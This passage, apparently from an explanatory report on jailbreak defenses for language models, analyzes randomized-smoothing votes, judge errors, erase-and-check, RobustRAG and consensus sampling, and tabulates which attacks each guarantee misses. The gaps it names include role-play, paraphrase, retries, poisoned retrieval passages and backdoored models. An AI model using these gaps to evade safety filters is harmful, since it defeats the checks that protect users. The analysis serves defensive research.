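Suppose an attack works on 80% of altered copies and the judge misses half of the harmful responses. The judge then labels 60% of the copies safe (the 20% that are harmless and half of the rest), and the vote among ten copies is "safe" 83% of the time. When it is, the system returns a random response from those labeled safe, two thirds of which are harmful. Including the cases where the vote is "jailbreak", the user gets a harmful response about 72% of the time, even though the defense's success rate under the formula is 83%.

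False alarms can also lead the system to return a harmful response. If two of ten responses are harmful and the judge wrongly flags five of the others, the vote is "jailbreak" and the system returns one of the seven flagged responses. The user then has a 29% chance of getting a harmful one, compared with zero if the labels had been correct.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges make many such errors on the output of attacks. The study used 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open models under five kinds of attack. Human labelers agreed with that judge on only 1,437 of them. Four other judges scored 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, and on average did little better than guessing. On answers to plain harmful requests, the widely used HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma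 model.

Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the other judges were all wrong about a response, the remaining one was usually wrong too. The study also found responses on which nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people.

These were hard cases because the first judge had already removed most of the obvious refusals. A judge's accuracy on all responses would be much higher. People labeled only flagged responses, so the study can't show how much harm the first judge missed. It does show that a defender shouldn't assume the judge is perfect when the input is an attack.

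Certificates for filters have a similar limit, because they prove only that a verdict stays the same, not that it is correct. A filter that always labels a particular harmful request harmless can have a large certificate for that mistake.

### Rewritten requests

A certificate that holds for up to a dozen edits covers a vast number of texts but very few of the ways to ask for the same thing. If an attacker hides a 12-word request in a story, bringing the total to 200 words, the new prompt is 188 insertions away from the original. A paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original request.

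Pratap and colleagues tested this on erase-and-check, whose certificate covers a harmful request with extra tokens added. They erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each of their 100 ordinary-language jailbreaks, starting from the end. The average attack success rate across six models was 13.2% at every depth, almost the same as with no defense, although the deepest setting removed an average of 198 tokens. A role-play prompt usually has no plain harmful request at its start for the filter to find, so erasing the end doesn't help.

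Their results also show how noisy such tests are. Adding a filter can't make a model comply more often, yet DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% without the defense to 11% with it. Variation between runs, errors by the judge or some other difference in the setup must explain the increase, so differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one defense works better than another.

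### Errors that add up

All the probabilities so far are for a single request, and an attacker can retry. The two-copy vote in the worked case fails 0.5% of the time, but 100 attempts raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once to about 40%.

This gap is the easiest to close if the assumptions hold. With $\alpha = 0.929$, increasing the number of copies from 10 to 20 cuts the failure rate from about one in 50,000 to one in 50 million.

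The same is true of the small chance of error in a certificate that relies on random samples. In the earlier example of a 20-word message with two words kept, the threshold was 78.4%. If every sampled copy agrees, 13 copies are enough to certify one message with a 5% chance of error. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate below 5% over a million messages, the defender needs only 70 copies per message. More copies can't correct a biased judge or make the certificate cover a request rewritten beyond the edit limit.

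### Four kinds of promise

RobustRAG and consensus sampling assume a limit on how many documents or models are bad, rather than making assumptions about fragility. Their guarantees can fail if an attacker exceeds that limit, and a defender usually can't directly observe whether this has happened.

| Promise | What is proved | What must be assumed | Which real attacks fall inside |
|---|---|---|---|
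| Bounded edits (masking, deletion, erase-and-check) | The verdict stays the same, or the filter still catches the request, for every text within the limit. Sampled versions have a small chance of error. | The attacker stays within the limit, and the filter judges the original request correctly. | A few changed words or, for erase-and-check, a short added string. Role-play and paraphrases are usually outside. |
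| Bounded poisoned documents (RobustRAG) | The answer stays correct whatever the poisoned passages contain. | The attacker controls no more than the stated number of passages, and enough of the others support the right answer. | One or two planted pages among ten, with false facts or hidden instructions. Flooding the results and jailbreaks typed by the user are outside. |
| A minimum number of safe models (consensus sampling) | The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. | At least s models are safe on the prompt in question, and the defender can read every model's probabilities. | A backdoor or hidden message in a minority of the models. A jailbreak that works on most of them is outside. |
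| Assumed fragility (SmoothLLM, DR-Smoothing) | The vote refuses with a calculated probability. | Altered copies of this particular attack draw refusals well over half the time, and the judge labels them correctly. | Nonsense suffixes like GCG's, if they are as fragile as the ones tested. Many jailbreaks in ordinary language are outside. |
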